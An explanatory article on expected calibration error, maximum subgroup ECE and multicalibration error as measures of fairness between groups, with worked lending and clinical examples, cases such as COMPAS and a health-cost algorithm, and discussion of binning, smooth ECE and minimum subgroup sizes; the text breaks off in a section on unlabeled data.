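# Expected calibration error, maximum subgroup ECE and multicalibration error as measures of fairness between groups

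## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be calibrated for a group?

Many machine learning models answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan or that a patient will die within 30 days. Expected calibration error, maximum subgroup expected calibration error and multicalibration error measure how far these probabilities are from how often the outcome happens, across everyone the model scores or within particular groups. Researchers use them to check whether a model that is right on average gives probabilities that are too high or too low for some groups.

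The model is a *predictor*, a function f that takes a case x (an applicant, a patient, a day) and returns a *score* f(x) between 0 and 1. The *label* y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

A predictor is *calibrated* if, among all the cases with score p, a fraction p have label 1. For example, if a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about thirty of them, the 30% forecasts are calibrated. We can't check a single day's forecast this way, because that day is either wet or dry. Calibration is a property of collections of predictions, so it depends greatly on which collection we examine.

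*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an artificial example. Over ten winter days, an algorithm gives city A an 80% chance of rain every day and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and on two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in each city. If a second forecaster instead gave both cities a 50% chance every day, rain would follow ten of its twenty forecasts, so it would also be perfectly calibrated when the cities are pooled. But its forecasts would be 30 percentage points too low for A and 30 points too high for B.

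### The same score should mean the same chance

The lazy forecaster's failure becomes a question of fairness when the cities are replaced by groups of people. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) calls the relevant condition "calibration within groups". It requires that, among the people in each group who receive a given score, the fraction with label 1 equal that score. If a risk tool gives 0.6 to some men and some women, the event should occur for 60% of those men and 60% of those women.

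They argue that calibration within groups is a form of fairness because it affects how people use the scores. Suppose that among people who score 0.6, the outcome occurs for 70% of one group and 50% of another. A judge or doctor who knows this has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups. Calibration within each group removes that incentive.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version of the condition. It requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, and that rate need not equal the score. A model that gives 0.3 to people who reoffend half the time in every group meets this version but not the stricter one of Kleinberg and colleagues. The weaker version suits instruments whose scores are not probabilities. The three calibration errors compare outcomes with the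 score itself, so they measure departures from the stricter version.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) write in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the use of calibration within groups as a fairness criterion arguably dates back to work by Cleary in 1968. Chouldechova notes that it is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, where a calibrated instrument is considered "free from predictive bias".

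Calibration within groups became part of the debate about algorithms largely through COMPAS, a commercial tool that sorts criminal defendants into ten levels of risk. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not to have received a high-risk assessment. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that Black and white defendants at the same risk level reoffended at similar rates, so the scores were approximately calibrated. Both sides were factually correct. When groups reoffend at different overall rates, a score generally cannot be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates across them.

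### What happens when scores mean different things

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients who need extra help. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for a care management programme, and a score above the 55th sent the patient's details to a doctor for consideration. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

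The problem was the choice of label. The algorithm predicted health care costs, and unequal access to care meant that an average of $1,801 less per year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

The algorithm was trained to predict cost, and its scores were well calibrated for cost across races. Hansen and colleagues, like many others, cite it as a case of miscalibration by race, which is correct only if the outcome of interest is health. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Autor (2025), reproduces the relevant pages of the study. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the following year and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These scores ranked predicted spending and were not probabilities, but the check is still to compare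 what happened to people with equal scores. An audit that used only the cost data would have found little wrong. A claim that a model is calibrated always concerns one particular label, and someone has to decide whether that label is the right one.

In other medical cases, the predicted risk itself is wrong. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a risk algorithm, one of which could use race as an input. The race-blind version understated the risk of Black participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind version and 74.4% under the race-adjusted version, which was better calibrated. When a high score leads to screening or other preventive care, patients whose scores are too low can miss that care.

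An overestimate can cause the same kind of harm when the score is used for a different decision. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* reviews a study of 166,751 intensive care patients, which found that three standard severity scores consistently overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. Hospitals may consult such scores when they ration treatment in a crisis, which puts patients with a high predicted risk of death at a disadvantage. Who is harmed by a calibration error therefore depends on the decision the score informs as well as the direction of the error.

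The usual measures of accuracy can miss these problems. Fairness audits in medical imaging have relied mainly on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases with label 1 above those with label 0. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) points out that ranking doesn't show whether a model over- or underestimates a subgroup's risk. For example, halving all of a calibrated model's scores would make nearly all of its probabilities wrong without changing the ranking.

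*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* audits both the AUROC and the calibration of a model that predicts death within 30 days of admission to intensive care. AUROC was high in every racial group, between 0.88 and 0.91, but calibration gaps exceeded 0.02 in two groups, one of 895 Black or African American patients and one of 1,826 patients whose race was "other or unknown". The researchers flagged both groups for recalibration before any deployment. They describe these subgroup estimates as exploratory.

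Recalibration of this sort is a form of *post-processing*, or adjusting a trained model's scores without retraining it. It can greatly improve calibration without fully closing the gap between groups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that a model already in hospital use had a calibration intercept of −1.07 for Black patients and −1.17 for white patients. An intercept of zero is ideal, and negative values mean that predicted risks tend to be too high. After recalibration, the intercepts were 0 and −0.15 respectively. Calibration improved significantly for both groups, though by some measures it still differed between them.

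### From a few groups to many

A model can be calibrated across one set of groups but not another, so whether it passes depends on which groups are tested. Chouldechova cites early findings suggesting that the PCRA, a risk tool for people under federal supervision after a conviction in the United States, was calibrated with respect to race but not gender.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that calibration over one large group is too coarse a guarantee. For example, half the members of a disadvantaged community might be certain to repay a loan and the other half certain not to. A lender's model that gives everyone in the community a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for that community, but it treats both halves the same, even if information in the applications would have told them apart. A lender that sees little profit in the community has no strong reason to look for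 such differences.

Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires a predictor to be calibrated in every subgroup in a collection at the same time. The subgroups may overlap, and usually do. For example, a 70-year-old Black woman belongs to the subgroups of women, Black people, Black women and people over 65, and calibration has to hold in all four. In practice nobody expects it to hold exactly, so the original definition lets the average true probability at each score differ from the score by up to a tolerance α, and exempts up to a fraction α of each subgroup.

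The collection cannot contain every possible subgroup. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always assemble a set of people who did better than predicted, and some of them will have been lucky. Calibration on every possible set would amount to perfect prediction, which no one can learn from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on subgroups that a reasonably simple rule could have picked out from the data in advance, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. These subgroups need not relate to race, sex or another legally protected trait.

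In applied work, Hansen and colleagues defined between 10 and 20 overlapping subgroups for each of their datasets, mostly from attributes that a practitioner might consider sensitive. For a dataset on income in the United States, the subgroups included "Seniors", "Multiracial" and "Black Women". A finite list like this leaves out many subgroups that a theorist would include, but one can measure every subgroup on it.

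### Subgroups, score bins and cells

Measuring calibration on real data requires checking particular scores within each group, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low in the group's average. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black, white, male and female patients alike. But the average absolute calibration error was 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008 to 0.012 for the others, a small gap that the group averages could not have shown.

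But few people share exactly the same score, so evaluators usually pool nearby scores. *MCGrad* (2025), a paper on multicalibration at web scale, says that multicalibration differs from calibration by considering the intersection of a score interval with a protected group. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, give a notation based on these intersections that can express all three metrics.

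Let G_1, G_2, ... be the listed subgroups, and let G_0 be the whole population. The *subgroup mass* μ_g is the share of the population that belongs to G_g. The *score bins* are K intervals that divide the range of scores from 0 to 1; ten bins of width 0.1 are a common choice. A *cell* is the set of cases in subgroup g with scores in bin b. Each case falls into only one bin, but it belongs to one cell for each of its subgroups.

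For a single case, the residual is the label minus the score, y − f(x). The *cell residual* adds these up over the cell and divides by n, the number of cases in the whole population:

m(g,b) = (1/n) × the sum of (y − f(x)) over all cases in subgroup g and bin b

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are under 25, so the under-25 subgroup has mass 0.2. Forty of these young applicants have scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and their scores average 0.65, so the model in effect predicts that 26 of them will repay, but only 20 do. The residuals in this cell sum to 20 − 26 = −6, and dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives m(g,b) = −0.006. The minus sign means the model overstated these applicants' chances of repaying.

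The residual of −0.006 is small even though the model was wrong by 15 percentage points within the cell, where it predicted 65% repayment and 50% of applicants repaid. The residual multiplies this error by the cell's share of all applicants, which is only 4%, giving 0.04 × (0.50 − 0.65) = −0.006.

Now suppose the same bin holds 160 older applicants, also with an average score of 0.65. The model predicts that 104 of them will repay, and 110 do, so their residuals sum to +6. The residual for the whole population in this bin, m(0,b), is then zero, and a check that ignored age would find no miscalibration, as in the example of the two cities.

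The three metrics each reduce a table of cell residuals to one number. Expected calibration error (ECE) sums the absolute residual of each bin over the whole population. Maximum subgroup ECE (maxECE) computes ECE within each listed subgroup, relative to that subgroup's size, and takes the largest value. Multicalibration error (MC) is the largest absolute average residual over a chosen set of tests, called *witnesses*. When each test selects one cell, MC is the largest absolute cell residual in the table.

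## How is binned expected calibration error computed?

Binned expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's scores and how often the outcome happens, measured one score bin at a time. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) introduced it in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, a paper on post-processing the scores of yes-or-no classifiers. The calculation needs only a score and a label for each case:

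1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into K bins and put each case in the bin that contains its score.
2. In each bin, compute the mean score and the observed rate, which is the fraction of cases with label 1.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two. This is the bin's gap.
4. Multiply the gap by the bin's share of all cases.
5. Add up the results.

If n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the number of cases overall, then

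ECE = the sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |observed rate in b − mean score in b|

Suppose a model scores 1,000 cases and we use three bins:

| Score bin | Cases | Mean score | Observed rate | Gap | Share of cases | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

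The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.049, so the scores miss the observed rates by 4.9 percentage points on average.

Each number in the last column is the absolute value of a cell residual for the whole population, |m(0,b)|. The observed rate is the sum of the labels in the bin divided by n_b, and the mean score is the sum of the scores divided by n_b, so their difference is the sum of the residuals y − f(x) divided by n_b. Multiplying by n_b/n gives the sum of the residuals divided by n, which is m(0,b). In the lowest bin, the scores sum to 100 and the labels sum to 125, so the residuals sum to +25 and m(0,b) is +0.025. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) defines binned ECE as this sum of absolute average residuals.

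Taking absolute values removes the direction of the errors. In the example, the model's scores are too low for low-scoring cases and too high for the rest. The signed residuals (+0.025, −0.018 and −0.006) sum to only +0.001, because the mean score over all 1,000 cases is 0.410 and 411 of them have label 1. An evaluator who compared only these two averages would find almost nothing wrong.

### The chance of the event or confidence in the answer?

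Two different quantities are called ECE. The version above uses the probability of the *positive class*, meaning the probability that the label is 1. Much of the work on neural networks instead follows *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), in which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues studied models that choose among many classes, such as the possible contents of a photograph. They compared the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its top answer, with how often that answer was correct. The arithmetic is the same, with confidence in place of the score and correctness in place of the label. They found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

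Both versions can be computed for a yes-or-no model, and they can give very different values. For example, a lender's model might give 100 applicants a 0.3 chance of repaying and another 100 a 0.7 chance. In the first set 40 repay, and in the second 80 do. The model understates the repayment rate at both scores by 10 percentage points, so its positive-class ECE is 0.10.

For the applicants at 0.3, the model's top answer is "will not repay", with confidence 0.7, and it is right 60 times. For those at 0.7, the top answer is "will repay", also with confidence 0.7, and it is right 80 times. The model is right in 140 of 200 cases, or 70%, which matches its confidence, so its top-answer ECE is zero.

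Subgroup audits use the positive-class version because they check whether the predicted chance of repaying, reoffending or dying is too high or too low for a group. Futami and Ishida define their residuals this way. The top-answer version would not detect that a lender's model understated the chances of every applicant in a group, as in the example. Papers on image classifiers or language models often report the top-answer ECE, which doesn't measure how well a model would do in a subgroup audit.

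### The average gap and the largest gap

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues also introduced *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, regardless of how many cases the bin holds. In the table it is 0.06, the gap in the middle bin, although the lowest bin contributes more to ECE because it holds half the cases.

Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But a nearly empty bin can determine the result. If a bin held just two of the 1,000 cases, with a mean score of 0.9 and one label of 1, its gap would be 0.4. This gap would become the maximum calibration error but add only 0.0008 to ECE. Lane (2025) warns in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that maximum calibration error is highly sensitive to bin placement on small test sets.

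The name "maximum calibration error" is not used consistently. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a course note from the University of Washington, multiplies each bin's gap by the bin's share of cases before taking the maximum. For the bins in the table, this gives 0.025, the largest |m(0,b)|, instead of 0.06. The abbreviation MCE is even more ambiguous, since authors use it for maximum calibration error, for a class-by-class error that Lane calls marginal classification error, and sometimes for multicalibration error.

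### Choosing the bins and the gap

Evaluators need bins because few cases share exactly the same score. If every case had its own bin, the observed rate in each would be either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated. Suppose ten cases have scores very close to 0.7, and seven of them have label 1. They are calibrated as a group, but in separate bins seven would have a gap of 0.3 and three a gap of 0.7, for an average gap of 0.42. With a single bin for all cases, the error only reflects the difference between the average score and the overall rate of label 1, which would be 0.001 for the model in the table.

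The number of bins has to fall somewhere in between, and there is no agreed value. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, part of a software library for multicalibration, uses 40 by default. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated. An ECE figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the binning used to compute it.

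Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the number of cases. They propose starting with two bins and adding more as long as the observed rate rises from each bin to the next. This rule assumes that cases with higher scores have higher true outcome rates. To test it on ten image classifiers, they compared which of three recalibration methods had the lowest error under different measures. ECE computed with their rule agreed with a reference estimate of the true calibration error on the best method for seven classifiers, while the standard binned ECE agreed for three.

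Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. The choice makes a large difference when the outcome is rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of death below 0.1. With ten equal-width bins, all 900 fall into the lowest bin, which mixes risks of 0.01 with risks of 0.09. Ten equal-count bins would spread these patients over nine bins, but the tenth would cover every score from 0.1 to 1. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true error on average. But Lane notes that wide bins can't show how accuracy varies within them.

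The last choice is how to combine the gaps. Some researchers square each gap, take the weighted average, and then take the square root. For the table this gives 0.050, almost the same as the ECE of 0.049, because the three gaps are similar in size. The results differ more when a few scores are very wrong. A model that is off by 0.01 everywhere and a model that is off by 0.5 for 2% of cases and perfect for the rest both have an ECE of 0.01. With squared gaps, the first model's error is still 0.01, but the second's is about 0.07. Roelofs and colleagues use squared gaps in their experiments because, they argue, extremely poor predictions tend to do more harm. The squared version is never smaller than ECE, but unlike ECE it is not a plain sum of cell residuals.

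A gap in percentage points, squared or not, can look trivial for a rare event. In Lane's example, a model predicts a probability of 0.001 for something that happens with probability 0.01. The prediction is too low by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. Meta's library includes a version of ECE that uses proportional gaps instead.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Errors of opposite sign can cancel out within a coarse bin. Suppose a lender gives 100 applicants a score of 0.62 and another 100 a score of 0.68. If 72 of the lower-scored applicants and 58 of the higher-scored ones repay, both scores are off by 10 percentage points. But a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has a mean score of 0.65 and an observed repayment rate of 130 out of 200, also 0.65, so the binned ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.65 would raise it to 0.10.

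The *unbinned* ECE avoids this by computing a separate gap for every distinct score, then averaging the gaps in the same way. With unlimited data, binned ECE is never larger than unbinned ECE. A bin's residual is the sum of the residuals at the scores inside it, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so each bin contributes at most what its scores would contribute separately.

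The same argument shows that splitting existing bins can raise the population ECE but never lower it. Going from 10 equal-width bins to 15 moves most of the boundaries instead of splitting the existing bins, so the ECE can rise or fall. In a limited sample, chance differences between scores and outcomes push the measured ECE up, especially in small groups.

Binned ECE can miss miscalibration within a bin. To account for this, Błasiok and colleagues define the *distance to calibration* as the smallest average change in the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated. They prove that this distance is at most the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. With ten bins of width 0.1 and a population ECE of 0.02, the distance is at most 0.12. This bound is weak, and most of it comes from the bin width, but binned ECE alone gives no such bound. For cases where bins are necessary, Błasiok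 and colleagues recommend adding the bin width to the binned ECE and shifting all the boundaries together by a random amount.

Narrower bins can't reveal errors that cancel between groups at the same score, as when the forecaster gave both cities a 50% chance of rain.

### Small changes in scores, large changes in ECE

In the lending example, the unbinned ECE is 0.10, but changing every score to 0.65 would make the model perfectly calibrated without moving any score by more than 0.03. ECE can therefore be much larger than the distance to calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an extreme case, in which half of all cases have label 1 and the rest have label 0. A predictor that scores every case 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. A second predictor scores the cases with label 0 at 0.49 and those with label 1 at 0.51. The share of cases with label 1 is 0 at the lower score and 1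 at the higher, so both gaps are 0.49 and so is the ECE. A change of 0.01 in each score has raised the ECE by almost half of its possible range.

Making the change smaller doesn't help. A change of 0.001 would raise the ECE from zero to 0.499. Mathematicians call such a measure *discontinuous*.

With binning, the jump remains but depends on the bin boundaries. Any even number of equal-width bins has a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two sets of cases. Ten bins, for example, give an ECE of 0.49. With 15 bins, all the cases fall into the middle bin, which runs from about 0.467 to 0.533, and their errors cancel, so the ECE is zero.

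The value of 0.49 is arithmetically correct, and someone who takes a score of 0.49 literally is badly misled about cases that never have label 1. The objection is that a measure of miscalibration should not be so high for a predictor that a tiny adjustment would fix.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, show the same effect on a less artificial set of scores. They began with a nearly calibrated distribution, then raised the score of each case with label 1 and lowered the score of each case with label 0, by no more than 0.05. Binned ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

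It is less clear how often this happens with real models. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compares binned ECE with a continuous alternative it proposes, using trained image classifiers. The two were close, which suggests that the problem may be avoidable in practice. However, the paper describes these experiments as initial, and a bank or hospital that audits small groups has far fewer cases per bin than a typical image benchmark.

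### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's answer to these faults is *smooth ECE* (smECE), which replaces the bins with a gradual weighting over nearby scores. It starts from the same residuals, y − f(x). Binned ECE counts each residual fully in one bin and not at all in the next. Smooth ECE spreads it over the nearby scores in the shape of a bell curve centred on the case's own score. Where positive and negative residuals overlap, they partly cancel. The error is the total size of what remains:

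smECE_σ = the integral over t from 0 to 1 of |(1/n) × the sum over all cases of K_σ(t, f(x)) × (y − f(x))|

K_σ is the bell curve, or *kernel*, and σ is its standard deviation, known as the *bandwidth*. The formula has the same structure as binned ECE, but the kernel replaces bin membership and an integral replaces the sum over bins. Near 0 and 1, part of the bell curve would fall outside the range of possible scores, so the kernel reflects that part back inside.

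The bandwidth σ plays the role of the bin width, but it doesn't have to be chosen arbitrarily. A wider kernel allows more cancellation, so smECE_σ never rises as σ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this to set the bandwidth automatically. Exactly one value of σ equals smECE_σ, and that value is the smooth ECE. Binary search finds it by widening the kernel when the error is larger than the bandwidth and narrowing it when the error is smaller.

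For the predictor with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, a bandwidth of 0.01 is too narrow, because the kernels barely overlap and the smoothed error is about 0.33. A bandwidth of 0.1 is too wide, because most of the residuals cancel and the error is about 0.04. The bandwidth and the error are equal at about 0.06, which is the smooth ECE, compared with an unbinned ECE of 0.49. With scores of 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE would fall to about 0.02, and it shrinks towards zero without a jump as the scores approach 0.5. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's demonstration, smooth ECE stayed nearly constant while 20-bin ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

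They also prove that smooth ECE bounds the distance to calibration (dCE) on both sides:

½ × dCE ≤ smECE ≤ 2 × √dCE

The left side means that a low smooth ECE is good evidence that a model is close to calibrated. If it is 0.05, some adjustment that moves the scores by at most 0.10 on average would make the model perfectly calibrated. The right side is much looser. The same value implies only that the distance from calibration is at least 0.0006, so a moderately high smooth ECE doesn't prove that a model is far from calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show that part of this looseness is unavoidable, since a measure that uses only scores and labels, and not the features of each case, cannot in general determine the distance more closely than up to a square.

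These bounds concern the whole population, but an evaluator has only a sample. Błasiok and Nakkiran show that the number of cases needed to estimate smooth ECE to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases. The estimate needs still more cases when the smooth ECE itself is small. Calibration error in small groups therefore remains hard to measure, even with smoothing.

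The bounds above are also guaranteed only for an error computed at the automatic bandwidth. Some researchers smooth their charts the same way but set the bandwidth by hand. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes it at 0.05. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) checks a binned chart against a smoothed one with a bandwidth of 0.1, and the two mostly agree. These charts are still useful for seeing where a model's scores are too high or too low.

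Bins remain the better tool when a model gives just a few distinct scores, because each score can have its own bin and errors at different scores then can't cancel out. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of rain forecasts for the Finnish city of Tampere, which came only in multiples of 10%. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes the charts that accompany smooth ECE because they don't show how well the scores separate likely cases from unlikely ones, which made it hard to compare two common recalibration methods.

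Smooth ECE is also not interchangeable with binned ECE. On one dataset that Błasiok and Nakkiran plot, 15-bin ECE is 0.161 and smooth ECE is 0.138, so a comparison between models or groups has to use the same measure throughout. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* describes a third approach, which adds up the residuals in order of score and so doesn't require choosing any width.

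## How does maximum subgroup ECE work, and why divide by subgroup mass?

The overall ECE can be zero even when the scores are wrong for every group, as with the forecaster who gave both cities a 50% chance of rain. Maximum subgroup ECE (maxECE) avoids this by taking the largest ECE of any listed subgroup.

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. In each group, half the applicants get a score of 0.3 and half get 0.7:

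| Group | Score | Applicants | Expected to repay | Repaid | Observed rate | Cell residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 450 | 135 | 144 | 0.32 | +0.009 |
| A | 0.7 | 450 | 315 | 306 | 0.68 | −0.009 |
| B | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 6 | 0.12 | −0.009 |
| B | 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 44 | 0.88 | +0.009 |

Of the 500 applicants with a score of 0.3, 150 (30%) repay, and of the 500 with a score of 0.7, 350 (70%) repay, so the overall ECE is 0. Comparing each group's average score with its repayment rate would not reveal a problem either, since both are 0.5 in both groups.

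But the scores are badly wrong for group B. Only 12% of its applicants with a score of 0.3 repay, and 88% of those with a score of 0.7 do. If the lender sets interest rates by score, it will charge B's safest applicants too much and its riskiest applicants too little.

Futami and Ishida compute maxECE from the cell residuals in two steps:

subgroup ECE of g = (1/μ_g) × the sum over bins of |m(g,b)|

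maxECE = the largest subgroup ECE among the listed subgroups with μ_g > μ_min

Here μ_g is the subgroup's share of the population and μ_min is a minimum share that the auditor chooses. Group A's absolute residuals add up to 0.018, and dividing by its mass of 0.9 gives a subgroup ECE of 0.02. Group B's also add up to 0.018, but its mass is 0.1, so its subgroup ECE is 0.18, which is the maxECE.

### Why divide by mass?

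Before the division, the two groups look equally miscalibrated. This always happens when two groups make up the whole population and the model is calibrated overall, because the groups' total residuals must cancel at each score. But group A's total error is spread over 900 people and group B's over 100.

The division accounts for this by changing the number of people over whom we average. A cell residual is a sum divided by the population size n, and the mass μ_g is n_g/n, where n_g is the number of people in the subgroup. When we divide one by the other, n cancels:

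m(g,b) / μ_g = (sum of residuals in the cell) / n_g

As in the overall ECE, the absolute value of this sum is the number of people in the cell, n_gb, times the gap:

|m(g,b)| / μ_g = (n_gb / n_g) × |observed rate in the cell − mean score in the cell|

This is the usual ECE, calculated on the subgroup instead of the population. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) write subgroup ECE directly in this form in *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models.

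The undivided sum equals the subgroup's ECE times its mass. It measures how much the group's errors add to an average over everyone, which is useful to someone who cares about total error. A member of group B has more reason to care about the divided version, which shows that the scores of B's applicants are on average 18 percentage points away from the repayment rate of B's applicants with the same score. For A's applicants, the figure is 2 points.

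Without dividing by subgroup mass, a small group can never have a large error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), which uses an undivided group error, points out that this error is at most γ for a group with mass below γ, because no residual can exceed 1. For example, if a lender gives a score of 1 to every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and none of them repay, the group's undivided error is only 0.01, but its subgroup ECE is 1.

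Futami and Ishida give this as their reason for reporting maxECE alongside multicalibration error, which is not divided by subgroup mass. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports both an error weighted by group size and the largest unweighted error in any group, which it measures with smooth ECE instead of bins. However, dividing by a small mass also magnifies chance differences between scores and outcomes in small groups.

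### Which subgroups should an auditor list?

Adding a subgroup to the list can raise maxECE but never lower it. Two models' maxECE values are therefore comparable only if both audits used the same list of subgroups and the same bins.

Intersections of attributes matter because errors can cancel within a subgroup just as they do within the population. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men, and that 40 of the Black women, 60 of the Black men, 60 of the white women and 40 of the white men repay. Half the women, half the men, half the Black applicants and half the white applicants repay, so the maxECE over these four groups is 0. Adding the four intersections would raise it to 0.10.

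*Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, recommends checking intersections for similar reasons. It also notes that some sensitive traits are continuous, such as the amount of melanin in a person's skin. An auditor has to divide these into ranges, and a poor choice of ranges can hide a problem.

In practice, the lists of groups are short and depend on the available data. Hansen and colleagues built theirs from single attributes and pairs of attributes, such as "Married, Age > 60" for a dataset on credit card defaults. For a dataset of online comments, the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a particular identity, such as "Muslim". Roy and colleagues argue that audits limited to race and sex miss disparities linked to insurance, income, education and housing. Their own audit, on synthetic patients, covers 15 attributes and three intersections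 that they chose in advance.

A computer can also generate the list of subgroups. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) start with the whole population, pick an attribute at random, split the population at the median of that attribute's distinct values, and keep one side at random. They repeat this on the remaining people, stopping before the group becomes smaller than a set size, typically about 10, and add every group along the way to the list. This can produce combinations of attributes that nobody thought to name, but a group defined by six random splits may be hard to explain to the people in it.

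### Does the whole population count as a subgroup?

Futami and Ishida take the maximum only over the listed subgroups, and Hansen and colleagues also exclude the full dataset from their worst-group figures. Guy and colleagues include the full dataset as subgroup 0 in their own metric.

The choice makes no difference if each member of the population belongs to exactly one listed subgroup. The population's residual in each bin is then the sum of the subgroups' residuals, so the overall ECE can't exceed the mass-weighted average of the subgroup ECEs, which can't exceed the largest of them.

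Lists of subgroups often leave people out. For a dataset on income in California, Hansen and colleagues list nine subgroups: Black adults, Black women, women, people who never married, American Indians, seniors, white women, multiracial people and Asian people. A married white man of 40 belongs to none of them. If a model were miscalibrated only for men like him, its maxECE would be zero while its overall ECE was not. Including the whole population as a subgroup guarantees that maxECE is at least as large as ECE. Reporting ECE separately gives the same information and also shows which number is larger.

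### How small is too small?

Subgroups need a minimum size. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band in a widely used income dataset contain just one person. If the person in one of these groups has a score of 0.3 and a label of 1, the subgroup ECE is 0.7, and that single outcome would determine the model's maxECE.

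Hansen and colleagues only consider groups that make up at least 0.5% of a dataset, which they describe as a compromise. Post-processing methods tend to overfit when groups are very small, but auditing only large groups may guarantee little more than ordinary calibration does.

A minimum share can mean very different numbers of people. In their largest tabular dataset, with 195,665 records, 0.5% is 978 people, while in the smallest, with 11,079, it is 55. They set aside only a fifth of each dataset for testing, so the evaluation uses even fewer. The credit card dataset contains 225 married clients over 60, so about 45 of them would be in the test set, spread over ten score bins. Guy and colleagues instead suggest a minimum count of about 10 people per group. That rule treats datasets of different sizes alike, but ten people are far too few to fill ten bins.

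The cutoff can also determine the result. In the lending example, group B has a mass of exactly 0.1. For the same model, maxECE is 0.18 when μ_min is 0.05 but falls to 0.02 when μ_min is 0.1, because group B no longer qualifies. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups from an analysis may further marginalise already marginalised people.

A low maxECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also names the groups that the cutoff removed. Roy and colleagues note more generally that an audit can produce the same clean result because there is no disparity, because it examined the wrong features, or because a group was too small for the test to detect a disparity.

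### Whose mass, when labels are missing?

Computing a subgroup's mass requires only the features that define the group, while computing its residuals normally requires labels too. When some of the data is unlabeled, the mass and the residuals may have to come from different samples.

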